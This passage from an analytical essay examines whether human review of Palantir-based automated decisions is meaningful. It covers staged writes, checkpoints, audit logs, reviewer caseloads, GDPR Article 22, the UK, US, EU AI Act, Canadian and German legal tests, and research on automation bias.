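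### Staged writes and Checkpoints

Palantir also uses the word "staged" for edits that no person reviews. With staged writes, a function keeps its edits in temporary storage while it runs, and the platform applies them all when the function finishes. In an example from Palantir's *Staged writes in AIP Logic*, one function reads a support email and creates a ticket, and another then assigns the ticket to someone. Later steps can use the results of earlier ones before other users can see them. If the function fails, the platform discards all the edits, so the data are never left half changed.

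Staged writes protect the data against incomplete changes, but not against wrong decisions. A sample program in Palantir's *Staged writes [Beta]* updates an employee's pay and stops with an error if the new salary is negative, but it would accept a wrong salary that was positive. Palantir is still testing staged writes and plans to turn them on by default for new Logic functions. A manager who hears that the system "stages all its writes" might reasonably but mistakenly conclude that a colleague checks them. To require that check, the agency must separately choose to stage the action as a proposal.

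A checkpoint interrupts users before a sensitive action and prompts them for a justification. According to Palantir's *Checkpoints*, more than 60 interactions can trigger one. The platform stores the justification with the time, the user's identity and the data involved, and a compliance team can read it.

A checkpoint's design affects how much thought it requires. Palantir's *Configure checkpoints* describes checkpoints that require users to tick a box, write an answer, choose from a list of reasons, or log in again. The platform accepts any free-text answer unless the administrator adds a rule to check it. The administrator can also let users fill in the text by selecting one of their five most recent justifications. This is convenient for someone who exports the same report every week, but a reviewer suspending benefits could use it to enter the same reason for hundreds of claimants without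 typing anything.

Palantir's *Checkpoint types* lists interactions that mostly concern downloading data, changing access rights or building datasets. It does not list accepting an agent's proposal. The configuration guide does mention a checkpoint for submitting an action, which an agency can restrict to one type of action, such as suspending a payment. A caseworker who submits that action by hand would then have to give a reason. It is unclear whether a reviewer who accepts a proposal would also have to give one, and under automatic execution no one is there to do so.

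### What the setting leaves untouched

Whichever setting the agency chooses, the software gathers and analyses the information before it produces a proposal. If a false merge has added a stranger's wages to Mary Okafor's record, the function will treat them as undeclared income, and the proposal, the preview and the decision log will all be consistent. The reviewer can find the error only by checking the separate records.

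The automation's condition acts as a filter, much like the agency's earlier cutoff at 400 claims. An automation that responds only to high-priority alerts depends on the person or system that assigned the priorities. If the agency tells its function to ignore income differences below £200 a month, a claimant with a difference of £190 will never appear on the reviewer's screen. If the agency sorts the proposals by the size of the suspected overpayment, the reviewers will reach the smallest ones last, when they have the least time left.

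The function's instructions also affect what a reviewer learns. In its supply problem example, Palantir instructs the model: "Return your one solution recommendation, do not list findings from every email." A busy manager may appreciate this, but sees only one solution, without the past cases that supported it or the alternatives the model did not choose. The agency could just as easily ask the model for the three strongest reasons against a suspension.

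Access rights can leave gaps too. The function runs with the permissions of the automation's owner, and the model can't read data that the user has no right to see. This is a sensible privacy protection, but if the owner has no access to hospital records, the function may propose to suspend a woman for missing a deadline even though she was in intensive care. Unless the agency has configured the function to list the data it couldn't access, the reviewer may not realise that anything is missing.

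### 108 seconds for each case

Suppose the agency's function drafts 400 proposals a day, and two reviewers each have six hours a day to deal with them. That leaves 108 seconds for each proposal. If the number of proposals rises to 800, each one gets 54 seconds.

Before the agency installed the function, its caseworkers examined 400 claims a month. Two people working the same hours for 20 days a month would have had 36 minutes for each claim.

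The software can draft proposals much faster than people can read them. If each run of the function takes 30 seconds and the software processes runs in batches of 20, it can draft 400 proposals in ten minutes. A manager who loosens a condition can double the reviewers' workload without hiring more reviewers.

The average also doesn't show how the reviewers would have to divide their time. Suppose it takes half a minute to read a proposal and its decision log, and ten more minutes to check it properly by opening the original records and telephoning the claimant. Reading 400 proposals takes 200 of the 720 minutes available, which leaves time for 52 proper checks, or 13 per cent of the cases. Reading 800 takes 400 minutes and leaves time for 32 checks, or 4 per cent. The reviewers would have to choose which cases to check based largely on what the function had written about them. To read and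 properly check all 400, the agency would need 12 reviewers instead of two.

A reviewer can easily check some proposals in 108 seconds. Confirming a corrected postcode, for example, can take ten. But 108 seconds may not be enough to review a proposal to stop someone's rent money, because the claimant may need longer than that to find the relevant letter.

The 24-hour limit makes the problem worse for an agency that relies on the Proposals tab. If 800 proposals arrive in a day and the reviewers spend 108 seconds on each, they will finish half, and the other half will soon disappear from view. Because the tab is restricted to the automation's creator, two reviewers also can't work through the same list. The agency would have to give each reviewer a separate automation covering half the claims, or build its own review screen.

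### What an audit log can and cannot prove

According to Palantir's *Audit logs*, accountable work requires a record of "who performed an action, what they did, and when it occurred". On its ethics page, Palantir also promises that audit trails will automatically document "decision-makers and their rationale", but the platform can store a rationale only if somebody supplies one.

According to Palantir, an automation's actions run in its owner's name, and both the edit history and the audit logs record the owner as the person who made the change. If a caseworker named Daniel sets up an automation with automatic execution in March, and it suspends a claim in June without his review, the log will list Daniel as the person who suspended it. If he had chosen staging and accepted the proposal himself, his name would presumably appear in the same place, so the name alone does not show whether he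 reviewed the case.

An agency can instead assign the automation to a service user, an account that belongs to an application rather than a person. According to Palantir, this provides continuity when staff leave or are away. It also makes the record of an automatic action more accurate, although the record no longer identifies a person who can answer for the action.

To find out whether anyone reviewed the case, an investigator would need the automation's run history and its configuration on that date. Palantir's *Automation history visibility and scope* describes one mode in which only the owner can see the history and another, which Palantir recommends where possible, in which colleagues with the right clearance can also see it. According to a version of Palantir's *Activity*, the platform permanently deletes an automation's history after six months unless the agency has stored it elsewhere.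 If a claimant appeals after that, the most useful evidence might no longer exist.

Logs are better at disproving careful review than at proving it. If the times show that one reviewer accepted 400 proposals in 20 minutes, each case got three seconds on average, which is too short to weigh the evidence. A gap of five minutes between two acceptances proves much less, because the reviewer may have been reading the file or doing something else. A record of accepting every proposal is also ambiguous, since the function's proposals may all have been right. Palantir's *Monitor audit logs* reflects a similar limit in its sample investigation of unusual data access. The investigator reconstructs which data the user opened and exported, then asks the user for context to find out whether the activity was legitimate.

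Palantir's public documentation describes the options customers can configure but not the settings any particular agency has chosen. Two agencies could buy the same software under identical contracts, and one could stage every suspension while the other lets them all take effect automatically. A police force or an army using Gotham may also have different screens from a benefits office using Foundry. In a white paper on privacy and governance, Palantir (2024) says only that the features it describes, including Checkpoints, exist "in some form" in Foundry, Gotham and AIP. To find out who decides, an outsider would have to ask the agency for its settings and each reviewer's daily caseload.

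## When does the law say that a machine has decided?

Courts and regulators can order an agency to hand over settings and caseloads that outsiders rarely see, but they still need a rule for judging them, and the rules vary. Some apply only if no person takes a real part in the decision. Others apply if a system's output strongly influences a person's decision, or if it assists that person at all. In Germany, the police need specific legal authority for the analysis itself, even if no decision follows. The invented benefits agency could therefore count as making automated decisions in one country but not in another, with the same software and staff.

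### Decisions without a person

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Although the article is worded as a right, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects.

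Article 22 makes three exceptions, allowing an organisation to automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. Governments will mostly rely on the third, since they can pass the law themselves, so a public authority will usually need legislation before it automates a decision. The GDPR's preamble mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as something a law might authorise. A parliament can therefore let software suspend benefits, as long as claimants can at least reach a human official, put their side and challenge the result.

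Suppose the benefits agency is in an EU country that has no such law. If it chooses automatic execution and a function stops a claimant's payment, the agency breaks Article 22. If it chooses staging and a caseworker accepts the function's proposal, whether it breaks the article depends on how literally one reads "solely". On the most literal reading, a single click would take the suspension outside the article, but relying on that reading would be risky. A nominal review or a routine approval is "unlikely to be sufficient", according to the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, which advises businesses to check whether the reviewer has enough information, authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation. The agency's reviewers have the authority, but with 108 seconds for each proposal they will often lack the information.

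Regulators enforce the article. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, according to *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) by the British law firm Mills & Reeve. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or whom it had flagged for suspected fraud, and it permanently closed the accounts of those whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. A benefits agency that let a fraud flag stop payments would be cutting off people's income in a very similar way.

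The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The change does not appear to have passed. A year later, Mills & Reeve still described the article as a right with three exceptions.

Police forces and prosecutors come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Its Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. It also forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as data about ethnicity or health.

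Article 11 of the directive will seldom apply to the ordinary use of a police platform, because an officer usually decides whom to arrest or search. Software that ranks 400 people for a detective's attention falls outside the article unless the ranking itself counts as a decision. The police would find it harder to deny that it does if a high rank automatically led border guards to stop someone on every journey.

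### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with new rules, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision counts as solely automated unless a person had a "meaningful" part in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or economic situation.

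Parliament thus made explicit what careful lawyers already took Article 22 to mean, but it also loosened the restrictions on automated decisions. British organisations may now make most of these decisions without having to meet one of three exceptions. They must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow a challenge. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data. For example, if the agency's function processed claimants' medical notes before suspending their payments, the agency would need their explicit consent or a legal ground that also serves a substantial public interest.

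The equivalent rules for the police are in the amended *Data Protection Act 2018* and cover only decisions with adverse effects. A force may also omit the safeguards where necessary, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A machine can therefore make a decision without the suspect knowing, and a person can review it afterwards.

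Britain's intelligence services are subject to a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If the reviewer from the previous section, who accepts 400 proposals in 20 minutes, worked in a benefits office, a regulator could well find no meaningful involvement and treat all 400 decisions as automated. None of them would count as entirely automated in an intelligence service, because the Proposals tab gives the reviewer an opportunity to reject each one.

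Ministers can also adjust the general and police tests by specifying, with Parliament's approval, cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A government could use this power to rule out three-second approvals, or to declare that a brief check of a fraud score is enough.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains the general test in *What is ADM?*, a draft of 31 March 2026. An organisation has to establish whether its system makes a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether it lacks meaningful human involvement. The ICO wants organisations to consider these points together, because those that misidentify the decision will look for human involvement in the wrong place. It gives the example of a hospital whose software predicts how urgently incoming patients need care. If the hospital triages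 patients by that prediction without meaningful human involvement, it is making automated decisions, even though doctors presumably treat every patient later.

If the benefits agency in the example withholds payment while the 400 claims on its list wait for review, no human takes part in the decision to withhold it. The caseworker's later review is human involvement only in the decision to suspend or pay. Withholding payment in the meantime therefore looks like a significant automated decision under the British test, and Article 22 would probably cover it too. If the agency kept paying until a caseworker had read the file, being on the list would have no comparable effect, and the selection would probably fall outside both laws.

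Some critics consider the British test too narrow. The American privacy group EPIC told the ICO that it leaves a "massive loophole" for people who act solely on a system's conclusion. That overstates the problem, since a person who merely passes on the conclusion is arguably not meaningfully involved. But the loophole would exist in practice if regulators accepted an agency's word that its reviewers think for themselves. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence of "inconsistent implementation".

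The guidance may still change. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, and the regulator must then produce a code of practice that courts have to take into account, though it does not expect the code to take effect before 2027. The regulator has also begun to gather evidence on AI agents. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) explains that these agents may update other systems without anyone approving each step, so a regulator may find it hard to identify the step where a person should have been involved.

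### How a credit score became a decision

A supposedly human decision can count as automated if the human review is weak. In December 2023 the Court of Justice went further and found that a score could itself be a decision, even though another organisation used it to make the final choice.

The CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. The woman asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained the method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

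Hesse's data protection commissioner refused to order SCHUFA to do more. The woman appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision under Article 22. The judges took the article's three conditions in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble includes "a measure" that affects someone. The judges read it broadly enough to cover the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
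2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, and nobody disputed this.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks drew "strongly" on the scores, and a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". That was significant enough.

The judges concluded that when a score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit, producing it is itself a decision.

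The judges also pointed out that if only the bank had counted as making the decision, the woman could have been left without an explanation. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic behind its scores. The bank might have had to, but generally couldn't, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated them. The ruling makes scoring of this kind unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies.

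The judges rejected SCHUFA's defence, which resembles the vendor's claim that software informs and the person decides. But they did not hold that every score is a decision. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site about constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could therefore be a decision when sent to a bank that always follows it, but only information when sent to one that doesn't. This test is awkward for a credit agency, which cannot control its customers, but it fits the facts better than one based on the product's name.

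For the benefits agency, it matters how often staff follow the software. Its caseworkers stop payment on only 30 per cent of flagged claims, so the score is far from determining who loses their benefit. But the score alone determines whose payments are temporarily held back, because this happens to every flagged claimant. If reviewers accepted 396 of 400 proposals from the AIP Logic function, they would be following it 99 per cent of the time, which can reasonably be called "almost all cases".

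The judges' reasoning did not depend on whether the scores were right. An agency whose reviewers accept nearly all of the software's proposals because the proposals are excellent could be in the same legal position as one whose reviewers never read them. Article 22 protects people by giving them an explanation and a chance to object, which a claimant can need even when the software is usually correct.

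The ruling is less certain to cover a score that an agency produces and uses itself. The judges stressed that three parties were involved, and that the explanation could get lost between two of them. A benefits agency running Palantir's software on its own data both produces the score and makes the final decision, so the explanation is less likely to get lost. The ruling applies more easily if, say, a national fraud office calculates the scores and sends them to local housing offices, which stop payments without knowing how the scores were calculated.

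### A principal basis, or a material influence

No general federal law in the United States corresponds to Article 22. The main rule for civilian federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It classes a use of AI as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

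A system can still meet this definition when an official signs the decision, because the definition depends on how much weight the output carries. That weight is hard to prove. If the benefits agency were American, its director might argue that a caseworker's telephone call to the claimant was the principal basis for a suspension, and that the software had only supplied a reason to call. That would be a fair description of the 52 proposals a day that reviewers have time to check properly, but they only read the other 348 and make no call, so the software's output seems to be the principal basis for those decisions.

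The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a wider test. It imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether someone is entitled to essential benefits, or to reduce or withdraw them, and several kinds of police software. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has already finished, checks for departures from earlier decision patterns, and preparatory tasks.

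A score can materially influence outcomes without determining them. Suppose caseworkers suspend 30 per cent of claims with a score of 80 and 10 per cent of otherwise identical claims with a score of 20. The score makes a difference, but it does not have the near-automatic effect that SCHUFA's scores had. Lawyers could dispute whether it was a principal basis for the suspensions.

A vendor could not get the agency's fraud model exempted by arguing that its list of 400 claims merely prepares the caseworker's assessment. A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and predicting from personal data whether a claimant is dishonest is profiling. Entity resolution is less clear. Software that only merges duplicate records, sold as a separate product, might qualify as a narrow procedural or preparatory task, even though it could wrongly attribute a stranger's wages to Mary Okafor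 and cause her to lose the benefit.

In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, the lawyer Pfeffer (2026) considers that the analysis tools German police use will regularly be high-risk. The Act bans outright police software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. This definition of support is stricter than the one vendors generally use, because the officer must have evidence against the person before the software contributes, whereas a platform that finds suspects works in the opposite order.

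The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them, and according to the National Law Review they will not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, the agency's fraud score may be classed as a high-risk system without being subject to any of the duties, including effective human oversight. The GDPR still applies.

The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. An army could therefore use Gotham to select targets without the Act applying at all, while a police force that used the same product to look for burglars would have to comply. Software that helps to choose whom to kill is thus subject to fewer of these rules than software that helps to choose whose housing benefit to check. (International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, applies to the army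 instead.)

### Canada's rule for systems that assist

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 for federal departments, defines an automated decision system as technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers. The directive therefore applies even to software that only assists a caseworker, which avoids much of the argument over how much a system influences a decision.

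The extent of a person's role matters later. Before using a system, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels based on how serious its effects on people could be, how long they would last, and how easily the department could reverse them. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

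The benefits agency would have to assess its fraud score even if a caseworker reviewed every suspension. It could probably automate a reminder letter. If a wrongly suspended payment could make a tenant lose her home, the assessment should place the suspension at one of the higher levels, and the agency could not automate it.

With a definition this wide, staff may start to treat the questionnaire as paperwork if departments have to complete it for minor tools as well as powerful ones. The Canadian directive is also an internal government policy rather than an act of parliament, and it does not cover national security systems. It doesn't prevent hurried reviews either, since a person can still make the final decision in three seconds. Even so, applying the rule to software that only assists officials seems the better approach for data platforms. Officials can't avoid the rule by having someone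 click to approve the software's output, and they have to examine the software before anyone has to prove how much it influenced a particular case.

### When the analysis itself needs a justification

The German Federal Constitutional Court considered an even earlier stage, what the police do before anyone makes a decision. Its judgment of 16 February 2023 concerned laws in Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse's police were using Hessendata, a platform that runs on Palantir's Gotham, thousands of times a year. Hamburg had passed an almost identical law but had not yet used it. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil liberties organisation, had challenged both laws together with other groups, according to its *Information and resources on automated data analysis*.

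The Federal Constitutional Court started from informational self-determination, the constitutional right to control the use of one's personal data. According to the official summary of its judgment, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), automated analysis interferes with this right for everyone whose data the police process. The interference comes partly from the reuse of data that the police collected for another purpose, and partly from the new knowledge that the analysis creates. Software can combine records to reveal connections that no single file contained, and the result may come close to a full profile of a person.

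The judges did not forbid such analysis. They accepted that it can uncover signs of imminent serious crimes that would otherwise stay hidden in police files, and that no less intrusive method would work as well. But the police need stronger reasons for more intrusive analysis. Analysis is more intrusive when it uses more data, reveals more about people, is more likely to produce errors or discrimination, or makes it harder to retrace how the software linked the data.

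The police may use the most intrusive kinds of analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as a person's life or liberty, and only if the facts point to a sufficiently identifiable danger. They may use less intrusive analysis to prevent less serious crimes. The least intrusive analysis produces only what officers could realistically have found out themselves with more time and effort. For this kind, it may be enough to respect the limits on what the police may use the data for.

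This is close to Licklider's distinction between thinking and the clerical work that precedes it. A platform needs little extra justification if it saves an officer three days of looking up addresses, but a great deal if it works out who is likely to be dangerous. How much it needs depends on what the police learn, not on whether an officer or a program takes the next step.

Both state laws failed because they set almost no limits on the data or the methods and did not distinguish between suspects and people whom the police had no reason to suspect. They would have allowed self-learning systems, open-ended searches for statistical anomalies and predictions of how dangerous someone was. The police could have created comprehensive profiles "with just one click", and might then have investigated innocent people whose data fit a pattern.

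Hamburg tried to exclude the most far-reaching uses by calling the process "data interpretation" rather than "data analysis". The judges found that this wording did not make it clear enough that the software would only show matches for an officer's search criteria and would not replace the officer's own evaluation. It also did not help that the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist, because the judges assessed what the laws permitted, not what the software could currently do. By that reasoning, a police force can't defend a law that is too broad by promising to leave a feature switched off.

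The Court declared Hamburg's provision void. Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, but the police needed specific grounds to suspect that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and to expect similar crimes that would endanger lives or the security of the state. They also had to justify each use in writing and could not include data from sources such as telephone surveillance or undercover investigators.

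The judgment concerns police powers, and a court would weigh a benefits agency's reasons differently. But it would presumably start from the same premise, that software scoring 20,000 claims interferes with the rights of all 20,000 people, including the 19,600 whose files no caseworker opens. The other laws discussed here hardly cover those 19,600, because nobody has made a decision that significantly affects them. In Germany, the legislature would need to justify scoring all 20,000. A model that predicts dishonesty from patterns across the whole database would need more justification than a check of declared incomes against payroll records, which a clerk could do by hand given enough time.

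### What German states have done since 2023

Four states have chosen Palantir's software for police analysis, according to GFF and a September 2026 news agency report, WNOZ's *Debatte über Polizei-Software «Hessendata» wieder im Fokus*.

| State | Name of the platform | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse | Hessendata, since 2017 | The state amended its law after the judgment. GFF filed a new complaint in June 2024, which is pending. |
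| North Rhine-Westphalia | DAR | GFF filed a complaint in October 2022. The state amended its law extensively in late 2025, and the Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaint in February 2026. |
| Bavaria | VeRA | GFF filed a complaint in July 2025, which is pending. |
| Baden-Württemberg | (not given) | The governing parties have agreed to work for a European alternative by 2030. Members of the Greens, one of those parties, have voted to stop using Palantir as soon as possible. |

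North Rhine-Westphalia's police may continue using Gotham. The Constitutional Court refused to hear a complaint, which leaves the new law in force but does not mean the court found it constitutional.

Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reported that Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised on the day of the judgment to create a legal basis for VeRA that took full account of the ruling. GFF alleges that the police nevertheless used the platform for at least a year without any legal basis. In heise online's *Police Data Analysis*, Constanze Kurz of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association that supports the Bavarian complaint, adds that police tests of the platform used real people's data for months and that the state's data protection commissioner learned of them from the press. Both organisations are campaigning against the law, so their accounts give only one side. If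 they are right, the police acted as though testing the platform on real data did not count as using it. Under the Constitutional Court's reasoning, the analysis interferes with people's rights even if the police call it a test.

GFF objects that Hesse's new law leaves the police to write essential rules themselves. The judgment lets the police write some rules, but only if the legislature sets the important limits itself and the police document and publish the details. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of the options the judges laid out, especially the option to restrict which databases the software may search.

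In *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, the jurist Botta (2026) argues that the interference starts before the analysis, when the police merge their records on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into one permanent pool. The laws set no threshold for including someone and no time limit for keeping the data, which he considers enough to make them unconstitutional. If the Constitutional Court agreed, a data platform's first steps, ingestion and entity resolution, would need their own justification. A witness to a car accident could then complain about being in the pool without showing that anyone had searched for her.

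Hesse's interior minister, Roman Poseck, defends the software by saying that it helped prevent a terrorist attack and that the police use it daily against child abuse, organised crime and human trafficking, according to the WNOZ report. He offers no figures, and much of the evidence would presumably be secret. But his claim is relevant to the legal test, because the judges had accepted that the software could be effective. They objected to laws that allowed its use without a sufficient danger. The licence for Hessendata is due to end in 2027. The police union expects an extension because it sees no comparably powerful European product, and Poseck is open to a European alternative if it can do as much.

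Changing supplier would not settle the constitutional question. *KI für alle* (Jennissen 2026), a critical survey of new police laws, finds that the federal government and nearly all the states (exceptions include Bremen and Saarland) are introducing powers of this kind, including complex automated data analysis. Berlin passed such a law in December 2025. The city's government says it does not intend to use Palantir, but an opposition politician replies that the law would allow it and any future majority could use the software (netzpolitik.org, *Linke und Grüne ziehen vor den Verfassungsgerichtshof*). The Greens and the Left have asked Berlin's constitutional court to review the law. Their lawyer expects a ruling in one to two years at the earliest, and the law stays in force until then.

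## How far do officials follow the output, and are their decisions better for it?

Courts and regulators can use how often staff follow a system to gauge how much weight its output carries, as the SCHUFA case showed. Assessing whether staff judge well also requires knowing when the system was wrong and what they did in those cases.

### What an agreement rate hides

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Two officers, Brandt and Costa, each review all 1,000 and override 30, so both agree with the system 97 per cent of the time. Brandt corrects 27 errors and makes 3 right answers wrong, which leaves 76 errors, while Costa corrects 3 errors and makes 27 right answers wrong, which leaves 124.

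Costa did no better than chance. One recommendation in ten is wrong, so an officer who picked 30 at random would expect to find 3 wrong ones. An officer can also do much better than chance and still make decisions worse overall. Suppose a third officer, Dietz, overrides 30 recommendations, 12 of which are wrong. He finds errors at four times the rate expected by chance, but he also replaces 18 correct recommendations with wrong decisions.

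| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Brandt | 27 | 3 | 76 |
| Dietz | 12 | 18 | 106 |
| Costa | 3 | 27 | 124 |

Fewer than half of Dietz's overrides were right, so his results do not support the vendor's claim. Getting more than half right becomes harder as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, an officer who made 30 overrides could correct at most 10 errors and would replace at least 20 right answers with wrong ones. The number of errors would rise from 10 to at least 20.

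The table gives every error the same weight, but errors are seldom equally serious. If Dietz's 12 corrections kept tenants in their homes, and his 18 mistakes each let an overpayment run for another month, his agency might reasonably prefer his 106 errors to the system's 100.

An agency can use an audit log to calculate how often officials follow the output, but it can't tell whether they were right to do so without knowing which recommendations were wrong. From 2014, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile but rarely did. Critics took this as a sign of rubber-stamping, and they may well have been right, but clerks would also have made few changes if nearly all the profiles had been correct. A low override rate does limit how much good the review can do, because clerks who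 change one result in 100 can correct at most one in 100.

### People who follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output even when other available information shows it is wrong. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had the help of a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and it was very reliable but not perfect. These volunteers missed events that the computer failed to point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. Volunteers without the computer did better at monitoring.

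Researchers call the first kind of mistake an error of omission and the second an error of commission. The way a data platform assigns work can cause errors of omission. The volunteers could have checked the instruments that the computer did not flag, but the caseworkers in the invented benefits agency never receive the 19,600 files below the cutoff, so they cannot notice what the system missed in them.

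More recent experiments have tested errors of commission in military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

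Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI, measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience, were the most likely to change an answer on an algorithm's advice. The estimated probability was 25 per cent for this group, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If this explanation is right, a short introductory course could make an agency's staff trust algorithms more. But the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training.

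A participant who switched to a correct recommendation did the right thing, so changing an answer is also not the same as automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated correct advice from incorrect advice. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

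The young civilians switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These percentages cover all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task, the rates were 18.2 per cent for the civilians and 8.3 per cent for the cadets. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a teammate that had been extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

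Military training may explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved that. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a language model. They were also much worse at the task, with 52 per cent correct answers in practice rounds against the cadets' 77 per cent. With only two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. However, adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups.

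The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in around 45 per cent of all trials, and they conclude that aversion to algorithms was more common than automation bias. This figure is hard to accept as it stands. The civilians' share was 718 rejections in 1,592 trials, so if the advice was correct in about half the trials, they would have refused correct advice nine times in ten. The count probably includes trials in which the participant had already given the right answer and the algorithm confirmed it. The result on wrong advice is more useful, though the cadets were students identifying drawings for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course points.

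People may follow advice more readily when it matches what they already believe, such as a stereotype, which researchers call selective adherence. Neither experiment was designed to test this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for it in a series of Dutch experiments that compared an algorithm's advice with the same advice from a human expert. They found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whether it came from a person or a machine. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the design with civil servants. They suggested that a recent Dutch scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made the civil servants more alert.

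The Dutch results are a reason not to assume that automation bias is a fixed trait of officials. They also show that the average rate at which officials follow recommendations is a weak measure of it. Even if half were the right share to follow, an office could reach that figure by following most recommendations against one group of claimants and few in its favour.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

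In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong because they wrote it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a software fault as a rare chance to study how professionals respond to wrong advice in their ordinary work.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide whether to have a report of neglect or abuse investigated. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that uses government records to predict, for each child in a report, whether the authorities will remove the child from home and whether someone will report the child again. The tool converts the predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest one. If any child's removal score is at least 18, the tool also labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

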